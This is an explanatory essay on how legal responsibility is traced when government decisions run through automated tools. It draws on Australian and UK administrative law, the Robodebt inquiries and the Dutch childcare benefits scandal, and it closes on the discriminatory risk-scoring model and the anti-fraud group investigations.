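# Tracing decision authority when government processes run through chains of AI tools

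## How the law assigns a decision to a person

Governments decide who receives a pension, who owes a debt, how many hours of home care a person gets and how much tax is due. Decision authority means the legal power to make a particular decision and the person or office that holds it. A chain of tools, officials and companies now usually connects that office to the citizen. For example, a database supplies an income figure, a program written by a vendor (a company that builds or runs part of a system for a public body) applies a formula, and an official clicks to approve. Some chains end in an automated decision, which takes effect without any official considering the individual case. Others provide only decision support, such as a score or summary that an official is meant to weigh.

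When a government decision is wrong, the person affected usually wants to know who made it and who could have decided otherwise. Scholars of public administration disagree about the answer. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) names three candidates: the official who relied on a system's output, the agency that deployed it and the vendor that built it. Administrative law, the body of law on how officials use public power, had rules for tracing a decision to a person long before this software existed, and agencies still rely on them.

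### From statute to official

Parliament gives a power by statute to a minister, the head of a department or the holder of an office created for the purpose. By default, that person must use the power personally, but no minister could decide every visa or pension case. The Australian Government Solicitor's briefing *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022) explains how others may lawfully act instead.

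One route is delegation. Where the statute allows it, the office-holder signs a written instrument listing who may use the power, usually by position rather than by name. The delegate then uses their own judgement and signs decisions in their own name. The office-holder keeps the power and may issue guidelines, but cannot attach conditions or tell the delegate how to decide unless the statute permits it. The delegate also needs statutory permission to pass the power to someone else.

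Acting in another's name works differently from delegation. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that a departmental official could exercise a minister's power to take possession of land on the minister's behalf. The court reasoned that ministers answer to Parliament for what their officials do and have far too many functions to perform alone. *The Gerry Adams judgment*, a commentary from the London barristers at Landmark Chambers, follows the standard textbook in saying that no delegation takes place in such cases; in law, the official's act is the minister's act.

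A decision is easier to trace if it was made under a delegation, which leaves an instrument and the signature of the person who decided. Under the Carltona principle, there may be no written authorisation, and the official can affix a facsimile of the office-holder's signature. A citizen may therefore receive a letter bearing the signature of an office-holder who has never heard of the case. The Australian Government Solicitor recommends that officials add their own names, but only as good practice.

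Some powers cannot pass to another person in either way. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams in Northern Ireland. Adams twice tried to escape, and courts convicted him for both attempts. The order itself did not settle whether the Secretary of State had personally considered the case. According to the case summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams* (2020), government papers released under the thirty-year rule indicated that he had not. Adams obtained an extension of time to appeal only in April 2017. The Supreme Court unanimously held that only the Secretary of State could make such an order, so the detention and the convictions were unlawful.

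An office-holder can also lose a decision to the officials who screen requests for it. Australia's immigration minister may replace a tribunal's refusal of a visa with a more favourable decision in the public interest, but must do so personally. In 2016 the minister told officials to pass on only those requests that showed "unique or exceptional circumstances", and they closed the others. A majority of the High Court of Australia found this unlawful in *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), because choosing whether to consider a request was itself part of the minister's power, and such a broad test left officials to judge the public interest themselves. *Davis* did not involve an algorithm, and the ruling concerns a power that Parliament had reserved to one person. Still, a program that sorted the same requests into "refer" and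 "close" would seem to face the same objection.

### Four roles in one benefit claim

The outcome in *Davis* depended on the difference between holding a power and screening the cases that reach its holder. For most everyday decisions, it helps to distinguish four roles: holding the power, setting the rule, preparing the file and approving the result. One official often used to fill all or nearly all of them.

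In a hypothetical case, a statute empowers the head of a benefits agency to pay a supplement to people on low incomes, and Mrs Dunne, who works shifts in a laundry, applies for it. In an office without computers, a local officer with a written delegation asks for her payslips and notices that back pay has inflated one of them. The officer concludes that "income" should mean her usual income and signs a letter granting the supplement. Some of the rules the officer follows may come from a headquarters manual, but the same person holds the power, interprets the statute for this claim, gathers the evidence, approves the result, and can explain all of it if Mrs Dunne complains.

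When software processes the claim, the agency head still holds the power. Two years earlier, a policy team defined income as average weekly pay over thirteen weeks, with a ceiling of $400, and a vendor's programmers turned the definition into code. The earnings figures come from the tax office. Mrs Dunne earned $380 in each of the thirteen weeks and received $600 of back pay in one of them, so the program computes (13 × 380 + 600) ÷ 13, or about $426, and recommends refusal. An officer sees the figure and the word "ineligible" and approves the recommendation, along with sixty other cases that morning. The refusal goes out in the agency head's name.

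It is hard to say who refused Mrs Dunne's claim. The agency head never saw it. The policy team didn't know about her and probably did not think about back pay. The programmers followed their instructions. The officer who approved the refusal saw an average but not the weekly figures behind it, and may not have known whether the system would accept a different answer. Her payslips would have settled the matter in a minute, but no one in the chain had the job of reading them.

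Rystrøm and colleagues write that in systems of this kind, discretion sits in the software and individual officials no longer exercise it case by case. The people who write the software may be poorly placed to exercise that discretion instead. In *iDecide*, a conference paper presented by Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court of Australia, Perry and Smith (2014) point out that programmers who translate law into code seldom have legal training. The systems are also too large for a counter officer to check. One that Perry and Smith describe, at Australia's veterans' department, guided staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules.

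### When a computer produces the answer

If the officer is removed from Mrs Dunne's case and the program refuses her on its own, it is unclear whether anyone has used the power. Perry and Smith warn against assuming that a power to delegate to a human extends to a machine. They ask whether the decision-maker would then be the programmer, the policy maker, the authorised official or the computer. Legislatures have mostly answered with a deeming provision, a clause that treats the computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder.

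Since 2001, section 6A of Australia's social security administration statute has allowed the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper that followed the royal commission into the Robodebt welfare-debt scheme, counted 46 pieces of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. Only some of these laws include safeguards. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* has a typical structure. It allows an office-holder to arrange for programs to operate under that office-holder's control, and it treats any administrative action a program takes as the office-holder's own.

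Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, *Use of computers*, allows a computer to make a benefit decision if an officer of the Secretary of State is responsible for its operation. For some decisions, an outside service provider may be responsible instead. This places responsibility lower down, with someone who might know how the computer works but did not necessarily choose its rules.

Deeming provisions give the citizen somebody to challenge, and an agency cannot easily disown an output that the law has already attributed to its head. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making*, drafting guidance last updated in March 2026, goes further and requires departments to nominate a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible. Its list of usual nominees also includes the agency itself, where the agency is a separate legal entity, which is hard to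 reconcile with that requirement. Perry and Smith call the constructs underlying deeming provisions "highly artificial", and Mrs Dunne's refusal shows why. A deeming clause would attribute the refusal to the agency head, whose name was already on the letter, but it would not help Mrs Dunne find out who chose the thirteen-week average.

Without such a clause, a court may have to decide what a computer's output counts as in law. The Federal Court of Australia had to do so in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had the power to waive it and had delegated that power to the office of Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The case therefore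 involved both of the older routes, delegation and acting in another's name.

Celantano spoke to Pintarich by telephone and noted that the tax office wanted the tax in full while it considered the interest. Celantano then entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter to lend him the money, and he paid on that date, but the tax office continued to claim the interest.

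All three judges thought the letter naturally meant what Pintarich took it to mean, but two held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. In their view, a decision of this kind requires a conclusion, reached through a mental process, and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so large a sum.

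Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. If Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with an error and signed it without checking, the letter would still have counted as a decision, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template differently. He also doubted that decisions would continue to involve human thought in the way the majority assumed in its test. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) regards this refusal as a missed opportunity.

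The reach of *Pintarich* is uncertain. It concerned an officer whose tool produced words he did not intend, and the majority called the facts "quite unusual" and accepted that their test might not suit every issue. Kerr doubted that such cases would stay rare, and Huggins agrees with him, given how many agencies now rely on automated systems. The ruling also leaves open whether officials who approve a recommendation without thinking about it have made a decision, if a decision requires a conclusion. In *Pintarich* itself, the taxpayer bore the risk of the agency's error, and the agency's own file notes helped to show that no one had decided to waive the interest.

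### Many hands, responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Legal attribution determines who must answer in court, but that person may not be the one who deserves the blame. Three ideas from ethics and the study of technology describe how this happens.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. In Mrs Dunne's refusal, the policy team, the programmers and the approving officer each did a small part, and each can truthfully say that the others contributed too. Responsibility in such a case is divided among several people, and a good enough record could in principle show which part belongs to whom.

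The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim in 2004, that learning machines can create a responsibility gap. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible. Better records would then not help, because there would be no responsible person to identify. *AI and Public Law* (Sales 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, similarly describes AI as a machine that seems to stand between any human agency and the result. The thirteen-week average leaves no such gap, since anyone could have worked through the arithmetic. A model trained on years of past refusals might leave one. Even then, as the Attorney-General's Department observes, human choices in design and training shape what a learning system produces, and somebody chose to install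 it. A complete gap is therefore harder to find in government than the theory suggests.

A moral crumple zone is a person who is wrongly blamed for an automated system's failure. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, took the term from cars, where the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, while the system and its designers avoid it. If the agency disciplines the officer who approved sixty-one cases in a morning, that officer is the crumple zone.

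### Five questions for every case

These situations can look alike from outside because each involves a wrong result and an official's name. Telling them apart requires asking about each role in the chain.

1. Whom did the law empower? The answer lies in the statute, any instrument of delegation and any deeming provision. It may be an office whose holder knew nothing of the case.

2. Who set the rule or threshold? This may be a policy team, a vendor or, with a learning system, whoever chose the training data and the cut-off. Statutes and decision letters rarely name them.

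3. What did the signer see? Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person approves a system, a document or a single decision, and it covers very different amounts of work. The Attorney-General's Department lists arrangements that range from a computer that merely extracts data for an official to one whose recommendation an official signs with no analysis of their own.

4. Could the signer depart from the output? Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, guidance for Australian agencies, advises them to consider at the design stage whether the decision-maker will be able to override or disregard the AI. A legal power to override is worth little if the screen has no field for it, or if the officer has a minute per case.

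5. What record survived, and who could read it? The Digital Transformation Agency also asks agencies what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning, and where AI agents pass tasks to one another the record has to cover those handovers too. Access matters as much as existence. Adams had to wait for the archives to open, and Pintarich borrowed against a letter while the note that contradicted it sat in the tax office's files.

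## Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme through which the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation behind the benefits. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme's central method, income averaging, was inaccurate and, as the Department of Human Services used it, unlawful.

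Officials had written advice to that effect before Cabinet approved the scheme. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) report on its investigation into six people referred by the Royal Commission, traces the approval almost hour by hour. The two inquiries still disagreed about who should be held responsible for it.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases each fortnight's income support on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers' annual summaries. Averaging turns an annual figure into fortnightly ones by assuming the person earned the same amount every fortnight.

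Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office's record shows income of A$26,000 for the year. The program averages this over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It counts that amount as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, A$13,000 in all, and treats part of the benefit as a debt.

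Human Services planned to spread the pay only over the employment dates the employer had reported. Accurate dates would have protected the person in this example, but not a casual worker who stayed with one employer all year and had shifts in only some months. In December 2014 the department's staff calculated that debts were 13.06 per cent higher with averaging.

For more than thirty years before Robodebt, compliance officers had used averaging when a full investigation failed to establish what someone earned in each fortnight. They first asked employers for details, looked for other records and talked to the recipient. Few people complained about the results, but the checks took time. For 2013–14, about 260,000 people had tax and benefit records that did not match, and the department had enough staff to review about 30,000 of them.

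Automation removed the officer's search for evidence. The program showed recipients the tax office's figure and gave them a chance to correct it. If they did not reply, or did not document their pay, the program applied the average and the department demanded the money. Officials described both the old and new procedures as averaging "as a last resort", but the old one used averaging after an officer had run out of places to look, whereas an unanswered letter was enough under the new one.

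### How averaging disappeared from the papers

Staff in Human Services' compliance branch developed the idea during 2014. In July a departmental lawyer, worried about accuracy, suggested that letters mention a possible debt without quoting a figure. Jason Ryman, the director working on the proposal, commented that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

Social Services officials heard about the plan in October. One later testified that it was so bad it made him want to swear, but he and his colleagues gave Human Services no sign of this. On 7 November David Mason, a policy officer at Social Services, advised colleagues that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that it was unclear how a Human Services delegate "could validly make a determination about the amount of a debt". Neither a delegation nor a deeming provision could fix this, because the statute based the calculation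 on each fortnight's income.

On 18 December a Social Services lawyer said, more cautiously, that a debt calculated this way "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", but nobody told Human Services before Christmas.

Human Services had meanwhile drafted a New Policy Proposal, the document in which a department asks Cabinet to approve a measure. On the checklist on its last page, someone had answered "yes" to whether legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether the measure required legislation. The NACC found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the draft. In January one of Ryman's staff drafted a question for the lawyers about averaging, but Ryman told her to hold it because "we are very safe based on the policy advice we have to date".

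By then the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, was looking for proposals of this kind. He took office on 23 December 2014 and asked Human Services for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. In January 2015 he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

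Social Services sent its objections in writing on 20 January 2015. Two days later Mark Withnell, the general manager for payment integrity at Human Services, deleted the description of averaging and the reference to new legislation from the proposal attached to the minister's draft briefing. Social Services asked for the warning about legislation to go back in, and Withnell suggested presenting it as that department's opinion.

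Morrison could read on page 2 of the finished briefing, called an Executive Minute, that the work "could be undertaken under existing arrangements", though policy and legislative changes would strengthen it. Social Services' advice that this particular initiative needed legislative change appeared on page 10. Morrison signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and keep working on the legislation.

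The warning stood for about a week. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that her counterpart at Human Services, Malisa Golightly, told her Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation. Wilson consulted a colleague and replied that, without legislation, the way of calculating income could not change.

On 27 February Withnell met two Social Services officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, and told them that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. After the meeting he had Ryman delete the sentence explaining that the assessment would distribute income equally over the period of employment. The replacement sentence was "The new approach will not change how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Withnell also had the checklist marked to show that no legislative amendment was needed. The proposal still covered 866,857 people, and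 its costings were still based on automatic averaging.

Some people at Social Services remained doubtful. On 4 March another of its lawyers, David Hertzberg, advised that the package clearly needed at least some legislative amendments. Kimber emailed Human Services the next morning to say that the proposal had to indicate this. Scott Britton, Ryman's manager, acknowledged the email, but nobody changed the proposal.

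A day later, the Australian Government Solicitor advised Human Services that the constitutional risk was low and that the spending needed no legislation. The advice concerned the government's power to spend money on the scheme and left open whether it could calculate debts by averaging. The NACC thought that officials might have confused the two questions, but could not establish whether they had after ten years.

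### What the signatures covered

The proposal then became shorter as it moved up through government. The Prime Minister's department limited it to three pages and the checklist. Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, received the costing at 8:36 pm on 9 March and cleared it at 9:22 pm. Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, signed the proposal.

The Department of Finance then condensed each measure into a "Green brief" for the Cabinet committee that decides on spending. The brief gave the measure's cost and the views of the central departments. Morrison testified that ministers concentrated on these briefs, discussed each measure and said yes or no. The committee met constantly in the weeks before a budget, for four to six hours at a time, and this proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio alone.

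The committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015. Its members were free to refuse, and the Department of Finance had opposed it. But the proposal in front of them did not mention averaging or the possible need for new legislation.

On 24 April, a month after Cabinet's approval, an official at Human Services gave a fuller description of the method to someone much more junior, Emma Kate McGuirk, a director of means-test policy. The official explained that averaging would apply whenever a recipient failed to respond. McGuirk replied by email that she supported the method as long as recipients had the chance to declare each fortnight correctly and "apportionment is the last resort". She could see what the program would do, but she seems to have approved it relying on that phrase, which had meant something else when officers did the work.

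### What the Ombudsman received

By the end of 2016, recipients and journalists were publicly attacking the scheme. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, began an inquiry. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging.

The department had the 2014 advice and a more favourable opinion from January 2017. The Royal Commission later found that the 2017 opinion was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it. A draft reply at 11:00 am on 23 February referred to both the 2014 advice and the 2017 opinion. At 4:21 pm the department sent a reply with only the 2017 opinion attached.

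None of the officials who might have removed the 2014 advice could remember doing so. Five days after the removal, a lawyer wrote that she understood the decision had come from "Deputy Secretary level", but she was repeating what a colleague had told her. Wilson, who held that rank, first testified that she could not recall making the change and eventually conceded that she probably had.

On 24 February, the Ombudsman's office asked for the earlier advice and any related notes or emails. This time Social Services sent a document that combined the two opinions, but withheld the lawyer's 2014 instructions, which described the proposal to be advised on. According to the Royal Commission, the department's covering explanation falsely implied that the lawyer had advised on a different proposal and that Human Services had since adjusted its use of averaging. In April the Ombudsman reported that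 the scheme was operating consistently with the legislation. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January, restarted it.

The scheme ran for over two more years. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a briefing from Australia's financial regulator. The government later cancelled the existing debts and repaid what it had collected.

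In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million. Murphy approved a settlement under which the government paid a further A$112 million.

Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little in the material before the court to show that ministers or senior officials actually knew it was unlawful. Political responsibility is also hard to assign. In the *Government Response* to the Royal Commission, ministers said the Abbott government introduced the scheme, the Turnbull government expanded it and the Morrison government defended it "until the last minute".

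### Whether ministers could rely on a signature

The Royal Commission had far more of the internal papers and reached harsher conclusions about individuals. In a sealed chapter, it referred six people to the NACC: Morrison, Withnell, Wilson, Campbell, Annette Musolino (chief counsel at Human Services) and Catherine Halbert (a senior official at Social Services).

In April 2024, the NACC declined to act. The decision drew complaints, and the official who oversees the NACC found that its Commissioner had mishandled a declared conflict of interest with one of the six. Former High Court judge Geoffrey Nettle then reconsidered the referrals and recommended an investigation. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led it, with Nettle as chief adviser, and examined 39 witnesses in private. The hearings were closed because the statute allows public hearings only in exceptional circumstances and because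 public hearings could prejudice a later trial.

On 11 March 2026, the NACC announced in the media release *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The Royal Commission considered how far Morrison, as a minister, could rely on a department's sign-off. It started from the Cabinet Handbook, which makes ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of the advice they bring to Cabinet. Morrison had signed a briefing in which he was told that the initiative needed legislation. Less than five weeks later, he took a proposal to Cabinet with a checklist indicating that no legislation was needed, and nobody had explained the change. In the Royal Commission's view, he was not entitled to rely on the proposal without asking why. It reasoned that if he had asked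 Wilson, he would have learned that Human Services claimed to have abandoned averaging.

Kilgour approached the same facts differently. Morrison was accountable to Parliament for his department even if he was not personally at fault, but her task was to decide whether he had been dishonest or acted in bad faith, and the NACC found that he had not. It held that a completed New Policy Proposal was in effect a warranty from the department heads that they had identified every issue and explained it adequately, and that ministers "were expected to and did rely" on it.

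That view rested partly on how government worked. Departments often began with opposing opinions and settled them while developing a proposal, so a change of position between February and March did not look suspicious. Morrison was not a lawyer and had dozens of other measures to consider. Other departments had also examined the proposal, and Finance in particular must have understood that the savings depended on averaging. Morrison swore that he had not seen the two documents as inconsistent, and Kilgour believed him. She also accepted his denial that he had asked officials to avoid legislation. None of the officials who gave evidence to the NACC had heard him ask for this.

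The inquiries also disagreed about evidence on the past use of averaging. Morrison had told the Royal Commission that officials told him about an established practice of averaging when recipients did not respond. The Royal Commission rejected his account as untrue, relying partly on four Social Services officials who knew of no such practice. The NACC heard from officials in both departments that averaging had long been available, but after an officer had investigated. It did not decide what anyone had told Morrison.

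The NACC's argument about the question Morrison failed to ask is less convincing. It supposed that he would have asked Pratt, who would have asked Wilson, who would have asked Kimber, and that Morrison would have been told that Social Services now understood how the scheme complied. The NACC found that Kimber had changed his mind by then, but also that Wilson still believed averaging had been dropped. If she had answered from her own knowledge, as the Royal Commission assumed, Morrison would have heard that the scheme no longer used averaging, the method that produced its savings.

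The idea of a warranty also leaves a practical problem. Ministers cannot reasonably be expected to redo the legal analysis for every budget item, so they need to rely on officials. But the assurance in this proposal rested on a checklist that Human Services had completed without its lawyers and on a sentence that Withnell had inserted to mislead Social Services. The NACC blamed the departments, particularly Social Services, for failing to warn ministers. It did not find Campbell corrupt, and Pratt was never referred to it. The signatures therefore protected the ministers who received them without making either signatory answerable, at least under a law aimed at dishonesty. Kilgour agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms but wrote that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption.

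### Why two officials, and why no trial

The NACC's findings against Withnell and Wilson were also narrower than the Royal Commission's. The Royal Commission had found that Withnell knew the proposal would mislead Cabinet and did nothing to correct it. The NACC found that he deliberately misled Kimber and McBride about averaging, but was not satisfied that he intended to mislead Cabinet, because Ryman and Britton might have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no legislation.

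The Royal Commission had treated Wilson's silence about the 2014 advice at a first meeting with the Ombudsman's staff as part of the deception. The NACC disagreed because the meeting was only about the scope of the inquiry and nobody there would have expected her to produce legal advice. It took a different view of her department's failure to send the advice once the Ombudsman had asked for it.

Withnell said that Golightly had told him to insert the sentence saying there was no change. The NACC thought it more likely that she had told him to deal with Wilson's objection and that he had chosen the words himself. It held that an order to deceive would not have excused him anyway. Kilgour accepted that Withnell was exhausted and that Golightly put unreasonable pressure on her staff, and treated both as mitigating factors. Golightly had died before either inquiry could question her.

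The NACC referred no one for prosecution. It makes findings on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It can also compel witnesses to answer questions, but the statute prevents prosecutors from using those answers against the witnesses in a criminal trial. Withnell admitted at a private hearing that he had drafted the misleading amendments and had always known that the proposal involved averaging. Kilgour concluded that without those admissions, a court would have reasonable doubt about Withnell's part in the events and his state of mind. Key admissions by Wilson were also inadmissible.

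### What the paper trail could prove

Few government decisions leave as many documents as this one. Because officials circulated drafts by email, investigators could establish that the reference to legislation was missing from the version Withnell sent at 4:27 pm on 22 January 2015, and that Britton received Kimber's warning six weeks later. They could also compare the two replies prepared for the Ombudsman on 23 February 2017 and, for most people who signed or cleared a document, work out which version that person had seen.

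The reasons for the changes were much harder to recover, because people had given them aloud. The only surviving record of Golightly's telephone call with Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, on 2 February 2015 is a question in Payne's notebook about what they could do without having to legislate. Golightly may have concluded from the call that ministers wanted to avoid legislation, but the NACC thought it more likely that she shared a general belief among senior officials that the Senate would block it. Withnell and McBride remembered Withnell saying on 27 February that there would be no averaging, but Britton, who was in the same room, did not remember this.

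Another gap concerned PricewaterhouseCoopers, the consultants Human Services had hired in 2017 to help with the scheme. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told the firm not to deliver a nearly finished report, which the department still paid for. When the NACC demanded records of any such instruction, the firm produced eight documents, but none contained such an instruction.

When witnesses filled these gaps, they were describing conversations up to ten years old and had read or watched one another's evidence to the Royal Commission. Kilgour thought Withnell had adjusted his account to fit. A same-day note of who had ordered each change would have been more useful than most of this testimony.

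The people with debts could not read any of it either. The Ombudsman had asked for the crucial advice and received only part of it, and the full set of papers emerged only through an inquiry that could compel evidence. Staff who help such inquiries may also suffer for it. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reported that an employee of Services Australia, formerly Human Services, alleged she was mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission.

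The Royal Commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislative change to be lawful, the Goulburn Post reported. The 2015 checklist already had a box for almost the same question, and officials filled it in wrongly. Kilgour thought it would be more effective to require a written opinion from an independent lawyer in the papers that ministers receive. Ministers could then at least see which lawyer had answered and what the department had asked. Kilgour made no formal recommendation because the Prime Minister's department had told her in February 2026 that the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's changes to the budget process, including requirements for independent legal advice.

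## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded large sums back from them. One of its tools was a model that gave each claim a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim was to contain an error. The model picked out claims for officials to check, and an official decided each one by hand. Unlike the averaging program behind Robodebt, the model never calculated a debt. It did discriminate, and people often cite the scandal as a case of a discriminatory algorithm, but the model accounts for only part of the harm.

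The benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare, up to 96 per cent for families on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the model. The tax authority pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so parents sometimes have to repay money even when nobody has done anything wrong.

### How the model selected claims

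Staff in the tax authority's benefits division built the risk classification model in 2013 and used it until November 2019 for both rent and childcare benefits. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter explaining the model to parliament, describes how the model used the draft decisions to score every claim between 0 and 1 before each monthly round of payments. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked the claims with the highest scores. The number they checked depended on how many officials were available, so a claim that went unchecked in a busy month might have been checked in a quieter one.

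The model learned from thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. Training identified features that separated the two groups, such as income, debts or the distance between home and childcare, and gave the most weight to those that separated them best. For example, officials had found more errors among parents who paid only a small contribution themselves, so a small contribution often raised the score.

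The results of new checks then went back into the model as further examples, along with some claims that staff had picked at random. But officials also cut benefits when parents did not send in documents, and sometimes when the office had failed to record documents properly. If nobody corrected the office's mistake, the model could learn to rate similar claims as risky.

Another feature was "Dutch citizenship yes/no", where a "no" raised the score. Staff included it because of a recent benefit fraud involving Bulgarians and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The deputy national ombudsman questioned its use in 2013, but the feature stayed in the childcare model until October 2018, when staff removed it because it no longer predicted much. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, concluded in July 2020 that using nationality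 in this way had been unlawful and discriminatory.

Officials did not examine the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims until late 2019. They found that people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes under €20,000 were over-represented, even though nationality had been removed from the model. The ministry admitted that staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield over the years but had not thought enough about its purpose or its results as a whole.

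The officials who checked the selected claims did not know the score or why a claim had been selected. This might have protected parents, since officials could not defer to a score they had not seen. But they also could not tell parents why the office had picked their claims, and they would have struggled to notice that the model kept selecting the same kinds of family. Amnesty International called the model a black box for this reason.

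The sources disagree about what happened to payments during a check. Amnesty International wrote that benefits were suspended as soon as a family was selected. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, families who already had the benefit kept receiving the same amount and waited only for any increase they had requested. New applicants received nothing until the check was over, which could take months, and the ministry accepted that this could put them in financial difficulty.

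### From a score to a debt

A hypothetical case shows how a check could lead to a large debt. A single mother pays €1,000 a month for childcare, of which the benefit covers €900. In November she reports extra hours. The model gives her claim a high score, and an official asks for her contract and receipts. By then she has received €9,000 in benefit and should have paid €1,000 herself, but she can prove only €700 of that.

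The tax authority read the law to mean that a parent who had not paid her full share was entitled to no benefit for the year, rather than a reduced one. The missing €300 therefore costs this mother €9,000. If the official also labels her a fraudster and her debt is above €3,000, she automatically receives a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which bars her from paying in instalments. She can object and then appeal, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, would have upheld the demand.

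Many selected claims ended less badly. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them, and the average recovery for childcare was 45 per cent. But about 3,100 of the 26,000 childcare claims that the model selected led to the harsher label.

One family's debts began before the model existed. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes a mother from whom the tax authority reclaimed considerable sums for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017. It took part of the money out of her rent, health and child benefits, and the growing debts left the family in severe financial need. The report does not mention a risk score. The model first ran in April 2013, and only on provisional claims, so it cannot have selected her claims for the earliest of those years.

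### The law, the fraud teams and the courts

If the model had made officials harsher, the people it selected should have fared worse than people selected in other ways. The benefits agency, by then separate from the tax authority, tested this in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). It compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that the office had checked only because the benefit was high. Each group contained the same mix of outcomes, such as stopped, reduced and unchanged benefits.

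Officials treated the model-selected group and the comparison group much the same. The law required a reminder before the office stopped a benefit for missing documents, but officials sent one in only 71 of the 221 model-selected cases where the parent had not fully replied, and in 14 of 197 cases in the comparison group. Excluding people the researchers had included because they were already recognised as victims, 29 per cent of each group later obtained that recognition. Model-selected people fared worse in one respect, as officials more often flagged them for a manual check of every future change (233 cases against 186).

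The researchers matched the groups by outcome, so they could not tell whether the model led to more cuts than other methods would have. They also did not examine whether it had picked the right people. The agency was studying its own past, although two outside professors reviewed the method. Still, the overall numbers are consistent with the study's findings. Of more than 80,000 people whom the model selected for either benefit, about 5,500 had become recognised victims by January 2024. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so the model had selected only a minority of victims.

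Many victims were parents targeted in group investigations by an anti-fraud team known as CAF. When a childminding agency came under suspicion, the tax authority stopped payments to all the parents who used it before looking at their individual cases. Openbaar Ministerie's *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021), a decision by the Dutch public prosecution service, refers to an "80/20" assumption that the approach would be justified in 80 per cent of cases and innocent people would suffer in the rest. Officials recognised the risk to innocent parents as early as 2013 or 2014.

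Ordinary software, with no statistical model, also contributed. By law, the tax authority should have suspended the advance payments while it investigated, but its computer system could only stop them, so officials did that instead. The Council of State ruled in March 2017 that this did not comply with the law. Whoever left the suspension function out of the system had in effect limited the choices of every official who used it.

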